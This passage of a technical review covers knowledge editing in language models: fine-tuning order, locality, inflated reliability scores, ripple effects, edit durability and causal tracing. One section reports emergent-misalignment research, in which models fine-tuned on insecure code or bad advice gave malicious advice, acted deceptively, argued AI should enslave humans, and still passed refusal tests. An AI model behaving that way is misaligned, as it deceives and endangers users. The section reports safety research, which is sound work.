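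This recipe needs 36 training examples per edit, or 360,000 in all. It also damaged the model's writing, and the score for variety of wording fell to 352. Adding ordinary Wikipedia text to the training brought that score back to 609 but lowered the combined editing score by 1.7 points. Gangadhar and Stratos did not try to preserve the model's general ability.

### Going back over the edits

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier studies used fine-tuning badly. Because edits arrive one at a time in use, researchers had trained the model on each edit until it succeeded, then moved on without returning to it. The paper calls this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, meaning that it goes through the whole dataset repeatedly, taking a small step for each example and shuffling the data between passes.

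Suppose a layer has two weights, both starting at 0, and its output is the sum of each weight times the matching number in a key. The first edit has the key (1, 0) and needs an output of 1. The second has the key (0.6, 0.8) and needs an output of 0. Training on the first edit until it succeeds gives the weights (1, 0). Training on the second then moves them to (0.64, −0.48), which is correct for the second edit but lowers the first edit's output to 0.64. Depth-first training doesn't return to the first edit, so this error remains. If training instead goes through both edits repeatedly, the first edit's output is 0.87 after the second pass and 0.95 after the third, and the weights approach (1, −0.75), which is correct for both.

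Yang and colleagues compared the two orders on four existing fine-tuning methods, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and two datasets. They kept everything else the same and still updated the weights after every example. With the FT-M method on LLaMA-3-8B and the ZsRE dataset, changing the order raised reliability from 75.3% to 99.7% and generalisation from 67.2% to 91.8%. On Mistral-7B, reliability rose from 41.1% to 100%.

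To see what went wrong in the depth-first order, researchers split 1,000 edits into five equal groups. By the end of training, 96% of the last group's edits worked, but only 51% of the first group's did. After five breadth-first passes, at least 97% of the edits in every group worked.

The old baselines had problems besides the order of training. Two of the four methods scored close to zero in either order. One learned only the last token of each answer, and the other let too few weights change.

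Breadth-first training alone also left the model badly damaged. LLaMA-3-8B's general ability, its average score on five tests including mathematics and translation, was 39.3% after the ZsRE edits, compared with 57.3% originally. Yang and colleagues improved this with mini-batches, which average the gradients of B edits before each step:

θ ← θ − η · (1/B) Σ ∇Lᵢ(θ)

In a batch of B edits, a change that only one edit needs shrinks to 1/B of its size, while a change that all of them need keeps its full size. This makes the steps less erratic. Larger batches greatly improved FT-M's general ability and slightly reduced its generalisation.

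### From 3,000 edits to 100,000

The final method, LocFT-BF, trains on mini-batches over repeated passes and tunes a better location, chosen by a sweep over layers and modules. It changes one down-projection each in LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and one whole layer in Mistral-7B.

Yang and colleagues compared it with specialised editors on 3,000 edits. AlphaEdit works like MEMIT but restricts each update to directions that leave a sample of existing knowledge unchanged. RLEdit trains a second network to turn gradients into weight updates. UltraEdit calculates updates directly with fast linear algebra. The models had to write out the right answer unaided, which is a stricter test than comparing two probabilities. The table gives the results for LLaMA-3-8B on ZsRE:

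| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | General ability | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 57.3 | – |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 9.90 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 12.31 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 | 22.7 | 55.9 | 0.22 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 0.58 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 0.27 |

LocFT-BF had the highest reliability in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, beating the next best method by an average of 33.7 points. It had the best generalisation in six. With LocFT-BF, each of the three models also learned about 98% of 930 medical facts.

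The method also worked at much larger scales. Yang and colleagues made 100,000 ZsRE edits to Qwen2.5-72B. Reliability was 99.8%, and general ability fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%, but generalisation to reworded questions was only 57.6%. Smaller models edited with RLEdit or UltraEdit lost much of their general ability after more than 20,000 edits.

How much of this success depends on tuning only one part? Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights on the same 3,000 ZsRE edits, using a standard training library for both versions:

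| Model | Original: general ability | All weights: generalisation | All weights: general ability | One part: generalisation | One part: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 57.3 | 87.6 | 40.4 | 79.1 | 56.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8 | 87.4 | 16.1 | 71.4 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5 | 84.7 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 60.8 |

The paper concludes that full fine-tuning is too destructive for practical use. That is clearly true of LLaMA and Mistral, but Qwen lost no general ability on these edits and generalised 9 points better when all its weights were tuned. On COUNTERFACT, Qwen did lose 5 points of general ability with full fine-tuning.

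### Poor generalisation on COUNTERFACT

LocFT-BF's weakest result was on COUNTERFACT, where generalisation was 33.2% for LLaMA, 39.5% for Mistral and only 11.8% for Qwen. Almost all the edits worked on the prompts used to make them, so Qwen had mostly learned to give the new answers to those prompts alone.

Yang and colleagues reply that COUNTERFACT puts irrelevant text in front of its prompts instead of rewording them. For example, it puts a stranger's name before a question about the baseball player Dave Winfield. MEMIT and AlphaEdit add random text during editing to handle this. When Yang and colleagues trained on five such versions of each prompt, generalisation rose to 50.9% for LLaMA, 49.7% for Mistral and 44.9% for Qwen. These scores were higher than those of MEMIT and AlphaEdit on all three models, and reliability and general ability barely changed.

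The comparison was unfair to LocFT-BF for the reasons given in the reply, but the improved models still failed on about half the prompts. Putting an unrelated name in front of a question is also a mild change compared with how prompts vary in conversation.

Smaller details mattered nearly as much. When Yang and colleagues ran LocFT-BF in the standard training library, without the random text, generalisation on COUNTERFACT rose from 33.2% to 71.5% for LLaMA and from 11.8% to 41.8% for Qwen. They suggest the difference may come from low-level choices, such as whether the loss averages over word-parts or over whole examples. These large changes are a reason to be cautious about any single generalisation figure for this method.

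Older forms of fine-tuning still generalise poorly. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested models that fill in hidden words in any order rather than left to right. With side effects held about equal, edits made with a MEMIT-style method generalised to rewordings much better than edits made by fine-tuning with a limit on the weights. The comparison did not include LocFT-BF.

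### What happened to similar facts

A more serious gap is that Yang and colleagues did not report locality. They measured general ability instead, arguing that it is a more direct and rigorous check for damage. But a model can do well in mathematics and translation and still generate the false claim that Kobe Bryant played baseball.

Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) measured locality in *KLOD*, as part of a test of their own method. They ran LocFT-BF from its official code on 3,000 edits. Locality here is the share of word-parts in unrelated answers for which the model's prediction is the same as before editing. The results for LLaMA-3-8B were:

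| Dataset | Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Original model | – | – | 100.0 | 62.1 |
| COUNTERFACT | AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| COUNTERFACT | LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| COUNTERFACT | KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |
| ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 83.4 | 74.8 | 36.1 | 35.3 |
| ZsRE | LocFT-BF | 99.9 | 89.2 | 51.2 | 62.1 |
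| ZsRE | KLOD | 99.9 | 86.9 | 86.5 | 61.4 |

LocFT-BF's edits on COUNTERFACT changed nearly all of the model's predictions for facts that should have stayed the same. On ZsRE they changed about half, even though the model's general ability was exactly the same as before. Measuring general ability is therefore a poor substitute for measuring locality, which is whether edits leave other facts unchanged. Specialised editors also did badly on COUNTERFACT, so the problem isn't limited to fine-tuning.

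Jeong and colleagues' rerun confirmed that LocFT-BF is highly reliable. However, they found a 20-point drop in LLaMA's general ability on COUNTERFACT, where Yang and colleagues had measured almost no loss. The reason for the difference is unclear.

Jeong and colleagues blame the usual cross-entropy loss. It rewards the model for making "baseball" ever more probable, even when it is already the clear favourite, and doesn't control what happens to the other answers. KLOD's loss has three parts:

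max(0, logit 0.85 − logit p) + 0.6·KL(q₀‖q) + 1.2·KL(r₀‖r)

In the first part, p is the probability of the right word-part and logit p is log(p/(1 − p)). This part drops to zero once p reaches 85%. KL measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. In the second part, q₀ and q are the original and current probabilities of all the other word-parts, rescaled to add up to 1. In the third, r₀ and r are the original and current predictions within the prompt.

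Suppose the original model gives basketball 80%, football 15% and baseball 5%. If the edit raises baseball to 85%, the second part is zero when the other two sports split the remaining 15% in their old proportions, with 12.6% for basketball and 2.4% for football. The second part probably helps with Bryant because it discourages the crude solution of making the model less likely to say "basketball" about anyone.

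KLOD still tunes only one down-projection and makes repeated passes, so the improvement comes from the loss. The second part of the loss accounted for most of the improvement on COUNTERFACT, where locality fell to 9.2% without it. Stopping at 85% without either KL term gave a locality of only 2.0%. KLOD's advantage also held over three random seeds, with an average locality of 46.5% on COUNTERFACT compared with 1.9% for LocFT-BF.

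Generalisation was lower with KLOD, at least for LLaMA. Raising the threshold from 85% to almost 100% increased generalisation on COUNTERFACT from 47.4% to 62.4% but reduced locality to 19.5%. Qwen2.5-7B did better with KLOD than with LocFT-BF on both measures, though its locality was still only 29.5%. After 150,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA, KLOD's reliability was about 90% and its locality about 60%, roughly twice that of LocFT-BF. KLOD is the better choice for a developer who cares about similar facts, but it still changed more than half of the unrelated predictions on COUNTERFACT.

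### When edits arrive one at a time

Breadth-first training needs all the edits together, but a developer may receive a new correction every day. Yang and colleagues propose keeping every edit and retraining on the whole collection whenever a new one arrives. If a short delay is acceptable, the developer can wait for a small batch. They did not test either option, but argue that the training takes little enough computation to be practical.

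The computing time depends on how often the developer retrains. At 0.27 seconds per edit, one round of training on 3,000 edits takes about 14 minutes. Retraining on all the edits so far after each new one would take about 14 days, while doing so after every 100 edits would take about three and a half hours. Waiting for a batch therefore makes the method practical, provided that the developer can store all the old edits.

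Depth-first methods avoid this drawback but lose earlier edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reported that ROME and MEMIT also lose earlier edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) reported that some of RLEdit's scores fell to zero when it had to finish each edit before starting the next.

Some newer editors are designed for edits that arrive one at a time. *HiEdit* (2026) introduces one that chooses which layers to change for each edit, and tests it on 8,000 sequential edits. It beat RLEdit by about 9% on reliability and 12% on locality, averaged over the tests. But on the paper's strictest measure, which counts only the model's top answer, RLEdit's reliability on COUNTERFACT was only 27.9% and AlphaEdit's was 11.6%. A developer who can collect edits into a batch would probably do better with repeated passes, though the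 paper doesn't compare HiEdit with LocFT-BF.

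## What else changes when a model is corrected, and does the correction last?

A language model that gives the new answer after an edit may have become worse at arithmetic or translation. It may still give other answers that contradict the edit, or behave differently on unrelated subjects. Further training may also remove the edit.

### Lost general ability

Early papers on editing mainly tested reliability, generalisation and locality. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was among the first studies of wider damage. They edited GPT-2 XL and two 7-billion-parameter Llama models, then tested them on eight tasks, including mathematics, answering questions and summarising conversations. Besides ROME and MEMIT, they used MEND, which trains a second network to turn gradients into weight updates, and KN, which looks for individual units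 linked to a fact and changes them.

As successive ROME edits accumulated, scores fluctuated but tended to fall. MEND and MEMIT can make many edits in one step, and scores usually fell as that number grew. KN did the most damage. A single KN edit changed less than 1% of the weights but reduced scores to almost zero on all eight tasks.

The damage grew along with the weight changes. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 10% of the weights in the edited matrix had changed by more than 17.1% of their original size. After 15 edits, 52.2% had. Gu and colleagues concluded that the model was overfitting to the edited facts, and proposed a remedy called RECT. It calculates each weight's relative change,

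δ = |ΔW / W|

keeps the changes with the largest δ and cancels the rest. Suppose that weights of 1.00, 0.10 and 0.02 change by 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01. The relative changes are 5%, 40% and 50%, so RECT cancels the change to the first weight before the others, even though it is the largest in absolute terms.

When RECT kept only the top 40% of the weight changes made by ROME and MEMIT, the edits retained over 94% of their original reliability and generalisation, and locality improved. The models also kept more of their ability to summarise and answer questions, but sentiment analysis remained a problem. Gu and colleagues left open whether RECT would still help after many more edits. On ZsRE, 3,000 edits with LocFT-BF barely lowered LLaMA-3-8B's general ability, so large losses are avoidable on at least that dataset.

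### Scores that overstate success

Many editing methods have a reported reliability close to 100%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six of them on questions from three ordinary question-answering collections. They edited Llama-2-7b-chat to correct its answers to questions it had got wrong, starting from a fresh copy of the model for each edit. On average, the edited models answered 38.5% of these questions correctly, compared with about 96% in the usual tests.

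Part of the gap comes from a practice called teacher forcing. If the right answer to a question x consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the usual score is

(1/n) Σᵢ 1[the model's top prediction after x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁ is yᵢ]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The test supplies the correct earlier tokens each time, whatever the model would have written. For example, the right answer to "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" is Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. Suppose that an edited model would begin its answer with "Marie". The test marks that word wrong, then supplies "Wilhelm" and asks for the next word. A model that has read about Röntgen can easily continue with "Conrad" and "Röntgen", so it scores 67% (counting each name as one token) for a question it would have answered wrongly.

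Yang, Sun and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on 3,000 questions to measure the effect of this and three other testing practices. The table shows the results as percentages, with one more change to the usual test in each column.

| Method | Usual test | Instruction added before the question | Model writes its own answer | Whole answer must be right | Model decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
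| FT-M | 100.0 | 93.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 98.5 | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 90.7 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 83.8 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 10.8 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 41.2 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

WISE and GRACE store edits in extra memory modules and leave the original weights unchanged. Supplying the earlier tokens inflated the scores of FT-M, ROME and MEMIT by 8 to 14 points, and cutting off the answer at the right length inflated them by 17 to 23 points. When the answer was not cut off, an edited model often gave the right answer and then repeated it, changed the subject or contradicted itself. For example, when asked when April Fools' Day ends, one model answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", where the target was "April 1st".

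Some of these failures therefore occur because the model doesn't end its answers, and a developer might fix them by training it to stop. The 38.5% average also depends heavily on which methods are included. GRACE scored 1.2% and WISE 21.6%, while the other four averaged 52%. Even 52% is far below what a reader of the earlier papers would expect.

When Yang, Sun and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, average reliability over three models fell to 9.3%. FT-M did best, at 40.5%, but the models it edited then answered at most 20.4% of unrelated questions correctly. ROME scored 0.1% on every model, even though its code had been corrected to calculate keys consistently. The original inconsistency may have contributed to the damage Gu and colleagues saw.

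LocFT-BF's high scores come from tests in which the models generated each answer without being given any of the correct tokens. Its advantage over older methods is therefore more credible than it would be under teacher forcing, which supplies those tokens.

### Facts that follow from an edit

An edited model can pass a test in free writing and still be inconsistent. If a model learns that the footballer Lionel Messi has moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, its answers about his league and country of residence may need to change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these consequences ripple effects and test them in six ways.

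The examples of the tests use a false edit that gives the musician Prince a brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The last column of the table shows MEMIT's accuracy on GPT-2 XL, averaged over recent facts, false facts about random subjects and false facts about popular subjects.

| Question after the edit | Right answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince | 29.0 |
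| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession | 35.3 |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe | 39.1 |
| Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe | 97.6 |
| Who is another sibling of Prince? | Tyka Nelson, as before | 73.3 |
| Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before | 39.1 |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions for which the model already knew the necessary facts, so failed edits and gaps in the model's knowledge can't explain the low scores. After an edit to one fact about a person, the model gave wrong answers to more than half the questions about that person that the edit should not have affected. Standard locality tests don't detect these errors if their questions are only about other people.

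One likely reason is that ROME and MEMIT tie an edit to a key that represents the subject's name. A question about Prince Roger Nelson probably produces a similar key, but a question about Nicholas Carminowe doesn't mention Prince, and the edit includes nothing that would make the model reverse the relation.

Across the models and methods, average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%. Larger models did better, and edits to popular subjects often had worse consequences. When ROME was used to edit GPT-J, accuracy on questions whose answers follow logically from the edit was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects have more related facts to update.

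When a correction failed, the model's answer usually still changed. In a sample of 200 ROME failures on LLaMA, 20.5% of the answers were unchanged, 45% avoided the question with words such as "unknown", and 34.5% were wrong in a new way or irrelevant.

Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. It beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. This is a good option if a developer has few corrections and can find the relevant one for each question. However, the comparison covers only older editing methods, so it doesn't show how well LocFT-BF or KLOD handle the consequences of a correction. That problem was still open when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) proposed another method.

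### Broad changes from narrow training

Training on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves in general. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect from training on incorrect advice in narrow subjects. Subtle errors caused slightly more misbehaviour than obvious ones.

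Later work has reproduced the effect in open models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models trained on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time on 168 prompts outside the training subject. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a rate above 40% for OLMo 3 7B after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Before this training, more than 95% of the model's answers were acceptable.

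A very small change to the weights can be enough. Turner and colleagues showed this in 2025 with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible form of LoRA. Such an adapter adds s·baᵀ to one matrix W, where a and b are vectors and s is a fixed scale. For an input x, the layer then computes

(W + s·baᵀ)x = Wx + s(a·x)b

The adapter can only push the output along one direction, b, by an amount that depends on x. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another language model grade the answers. Misbehaviour rose sharply whether they used a single rank-1 adapter or larger adapters throughout the network.

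Rao and colleagues also showed that a difference in answer length can make a correction look more lasting than it is. Training on about 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure the model and protect it against more bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the answers were of similar length, bad advice could misalign the model again.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Engels and colleagues offer a likely reason why small adapters have broad effects. They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, to always choose the riskier or the safer of two options, without labelling the options as risky or safe. They then tested whether the model could identify its own attitude to risk. An adapter on the down-projection of layer 22 alone worked as well as adapters on all layers.

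The single-layer adapter added nearly the same vector to the layer's output on every text Wang and colleagues examined, including a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. In the model trained to be safe, the words closest to this vector included "cautious" and "lowering". Adding a fixed vector instead of using an adapter also produced the behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents general concepts such as risk, and that training finds a direction that activates one of them. They did not test harmful behaviour, but if training found a direction for bad advice in general, that would explain why a model trained on bad financial advice also gives bad medical advice.

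A ROME edit is also a rank-1 change to a single down-projection, but it usually has a much narrower effect because of how ROME chooses the vector a. ROME uses its matrix C to make a·x small for ordinary text and large for the edited subject. Ordinary training has no such restriction, so a·x may be large for every input. How much a weight change affects the model therefore depends on which inputs activate it, and the number of changed weights is a poor guide.

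Training more weights can be safer than training fewer. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that rank-32 adapters trained on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. This result is an exception, since full fine-tuning has produced broad misbehaviour in other experiments.

Checking whether a model refuses harmful requests, a common safety test, would miss much of this. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on insecure code typically still refuse openly harmful requests. Rao and colleagues likewise saw little change on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of such requests. A developer who fine-tunes one layer therefore needs to check the corrected model's answers to ordinary questions on many subjects, as well as its refusals.

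### What an average can hide

Weight interpolation can also have side effects that average accuracy doesn't show. PAINT lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by less than one point in most repairs. ImageNet's standard test set has 50 pictures for each of its 1,000 classes, so a one-point drop means 500 more errors. Those errors could be one picture in each of 500 classes or every picture in ten classes. Average accuracy would be the same in both cases, but the second would be far worse for anyone who needs one of those ten classes.

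Measurements on separate groups are less common, and the results are mixed. Wortsman and colleagues tested their satellite-image model on the region of the world where it performed worst, and the averaged model did better there than both the original and the fine-tuned model.

By contrast, Kumar and colleagues' navigation model at α = 0.5 lost 20 points of accuracy on everyday scenes, even though its average score on navigation, counting and everyday scenes was 57.4%, up from 48.1% for the original model. A developer who chose between the two models by average score, as PAINT does, would have picked the navigation model.

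Choosing α on the evaluation benchmarks can also make the reported results look better than they are. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* does this and describes it as standard practice. If ten models were equally good and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best score would be about 0.46 points too high on average. Models with neighbouring values of α make many of the same errors, so the real bias is probably smaller. It can't explain the gain of almost 8 points on short queries, but it could matter for the 0.3-point lead over a rival on Fashion200k.

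Choosing α on separate validation data removes this bias. But losses can still go unnoticed unless the validation data include the groups and tasks that matter and the developer checks each one separately.

### Do edits survive further training?

Developers often fine-tune a model again after correcting it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited several language models and then fine-tuned them on common-sense reasoning questions. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 ZsRE edits that worked before and after this training.

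| Model | Editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Most edits to GPT-J survived later fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning removed most of the edits to Llama 2. AlphaEdit edits generally survived less often than MEMIT edits. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaEdit changes the model in directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, and later training can overwrite those changes without raising its own loss. Edits were usually more fragile when there were more of them. For example, LoRA fine-tuning reduced the success rate of 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J from 89.8% to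 50.0%.

The paper's headline figure for that last case is that 25.3% of the successful edits stopped working. But if each edit either works or fails, the drop from 89.8% to 50.0% means that at least 44% of them did. Some edits clearly stopped working, but the exact losses are uncertain.

Losing an edit doesn't necessarily bring back the old answer. One edit changed the model's answer about where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered "London". Edits whose new answers were common words, such as "English" or "piano", tended to last longer.

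Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether fine-tuning erases edited facts faster than facts a model already knew. They followed 50 edited facts and 100 original facts in GPT-2 XL through four kinds of further training. The edited facts were generally less durable. Editing lowered accuracy on the original facts from 100% to about 80%, but accuracy on them then stayed near 80% through the further training.

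After training on web text, film-review classification or instructions, ROME and MEMIT edits survived worst. But ROME edits survived best after training on other simple facts in the same format as the edits. Edits made with MALMEN, which uses a second network to calculate weight changes, survived about as well as original facts except after training on those simple facts.

Wen and Zhang found that freezing the layers that contain the edits helped protect them during later fine-tuning. In one test, they made the edits in layer 1 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, then fine-tuned only the layers after layer 40. The model retained edited facts as well as original ones. In another test, they made the edits in layer 10 and fine-tuned five adjacent layers at a time. The model retained the edits least well when those five layers were centred on layer 10.

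Cheng and colleagues reached a different conclusion after testing AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2. With 1,000 COUNTERFACT edits, the success rate fell from 100% to 57.8% when they fine-tuned only the edited layers, and to 60.3% when they fine-tuned only the others. They report that 90.6% of edits survived when they fine-tuned all the layers, and conclude that fine-tuning fewer layers removes more edits. But this figure matches the GPT-2 XL result in their main table. For Llama 2, the table lists success rates between 48.6% and 56.9% after fine-tuning all the layers. If those are the right figures for comparison, fine-tuning fewer layers preserved slightly more edits.

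Freezing the edited layers did not protect Llama 2's edits well. The position of the other layers may explain the difference from Wen and Zhang's result. An edited matrix responds to a key computed by the layers before it, so if training changes those layers, the key changes too and the matrix may no longer respond as intended. Wen and Zhang trained only the layers after layer 40, which left everything up to and including their edits in layer 1 unchanged. Cheng and colleagues trained the unedited layers, which probably included some before the edits. Freezing every layer up to and including the last edited one may therefore be safer than freezing the edited layers alone. A developer who can't do this should keep a list of the edits, test them again after fine-tuning and repeat any that have failed.

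## Does success at one layer show where a model stores what it knows?

Wen and Zhang knew which layers held the edited facts because they had put the facts there, so they could protect them by freezing those layers. Nobody has the same direct knowledge of where a model stores the facts it learned in pretraining. Researchers have often treated a successful edit as evidence, reasoning that if changing one layer changes the model's answer, the old answer probably came from that layer.

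If tuning layer 6 gives a model a new answer, then layer 6 can hold the change. Finding out whether it is the best layer to tune requires a comparison with other layers. Neither the edit nor the comparison shows whether the original model computed its old answer in layer 6.

### Moving the Space Needle

A program might answer questions about landmarks with three functions, each working on the output of the one before:

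answer = h(g(f(question)))

Here f works out which landmark and which property the question is about, g looks up that property in a table, and h turns the result into words. When someone asks which city the Space Needle is in, the program answers "Seattle". A developer who wants it to answer "Paris" can change any of the three functions:

| Function changed | New rule | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
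| f | Read "Space Needle" as "Eiffel Tower" | The Space Needle also gets the Eiffel Tower's height and age |
| g | Change the Space Needle's city to Paris in the table | None |
| h | Write "Paris" whenever the result is Seattle | Every other landmark in Seattle moves to Paris |

All three changes produce the new answer, for any wording that f understands, but only g contained the old fact.

In this program, a test for side effects would identify g. The same test is less informative in a transformer, because later layers still receive information about the subject. A late layer can learn to cancel "Seattle" and add "Paris" only when the subject is the Space Needle. This edit would pass tests of reliability, generalisation and locality even though the layer had never contained the fact. Similarly, in Lee and colleagues' image model, tuning the third block compensated for damage to the last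 layer.

### Causal tracing

To find out where a model computes a fact, one has to study the model before editing it. Meng and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced ROME, using a method called causal tracing. They ran a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the normal run, the model predicted "Seattle", and they saved all its internal vectors. In the next run, they added random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer. In the last run, they added the noise again but put back one of the saved vectors, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there. The effect of that vector is

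P(Seattle, with noise and one vector restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

If this is large, the restored vector carried enough information about the Space Needle to bring the answer back.

On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Late layers also had a strong effect at the last token of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to give its answer there. At the subject's name, the effect came mostly from the feed-forward parts of the layers. Restoring their output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

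Meng and colleagues then repeated the restoration while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers now had little effect, so their earlier effect must have depended on the feed-forward parts of the middle layers. They concluded that these parts retrieve facts about the subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

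The researchers tested this account by using ROME to edit a layer in the range that tracing had picked out. They took the edit's success on reworded prompts as support for the account.

### Edit success and tracing, fact by fact

If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly before editing. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer, restoring five adjacent feed-forward outputs at a time. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at nine of the model's 28 layers, one layer at a time, and scored each edit by

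(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. The score is 1 if the edit makes the model certain of it.

At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit score was −0.13. Facts with a stronger trace there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Tracing also placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit, with some in layers 1 to 3 and others in 16 to 20.

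Hase and colleagues then tried to predict the edit scores from the layer and the tracing effect. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added almost nothing once the layer was known.

These percentages make the choice of layer look more important than it was. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation explained by layer is therefore probably the difference between the last layer and the rest, and scores within a layer vary too little to leave much for tracing to predict. However, the result also held for other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, and for other measures, models and datasets, so ROME's high scores are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The similar scores across layers also make it hard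 to infer storage from editing, because an edit that works about as well at layer 25 as at layer 5 can't show which of them held the fact.

The researchers also changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. In one version, "fact forcing", the edit has to make the model give the true answer when noise is added to the subject's name. Tracing results were related to edit success in this version, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better. A developer would have done better by always picking an early-to-middle layer than by following the trace. Tracing therefore does measure something about how a model recovers an answer from a noisy prompt, but replacing the answer to a clean prompt is a different problem.

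### The case for localisation

Meng and colleagues had already found that edits worked best around the layers where tracing effects were largest. But they averaged both edit success and tracing effects over many facts, and Hase and colleagues object that the relationship disappears for individual facts. The averages could match for a reason unrelated to storage. By the middle layers, a model has combined the tokens of a name into a representation of one subject, and still has many layers left to use whatever an edit adds. The middle layers would then suit edits to any fact, wherever the model had stored it.

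A better defence of localisation is to conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. If so, edits should work about equally well in all of them, and differences between facts should hardly matter. Hase and colleagues' results for the middle layers fit this. But if the layers are interchangeable, a successful edit can't show which middle layer stores a fact. The conjecture also doesn't explain why edits work in layers well outside the middle.

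The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome* makes a more modest defence. It shows that ROME's edits have many limitations, but its author hopes that such interventions still add some confidence in causal tracing, even if they can't validate it. This is fair, since a failed edit at the traced layer would have counted against the hypothesis that the layer stores the fact. A success is stronger evidence if edits rarely succeed in layers that don't store the fact. Suppose that an edit works 99% of the time in a layer that stores the fact and 96% of the time in one that doesn't. A success then multiplies the odds that the layer stores the fact by 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03. If edits worked only 10% of the time in layers that don't store the fact, a success would multiply the odds by almost 10.

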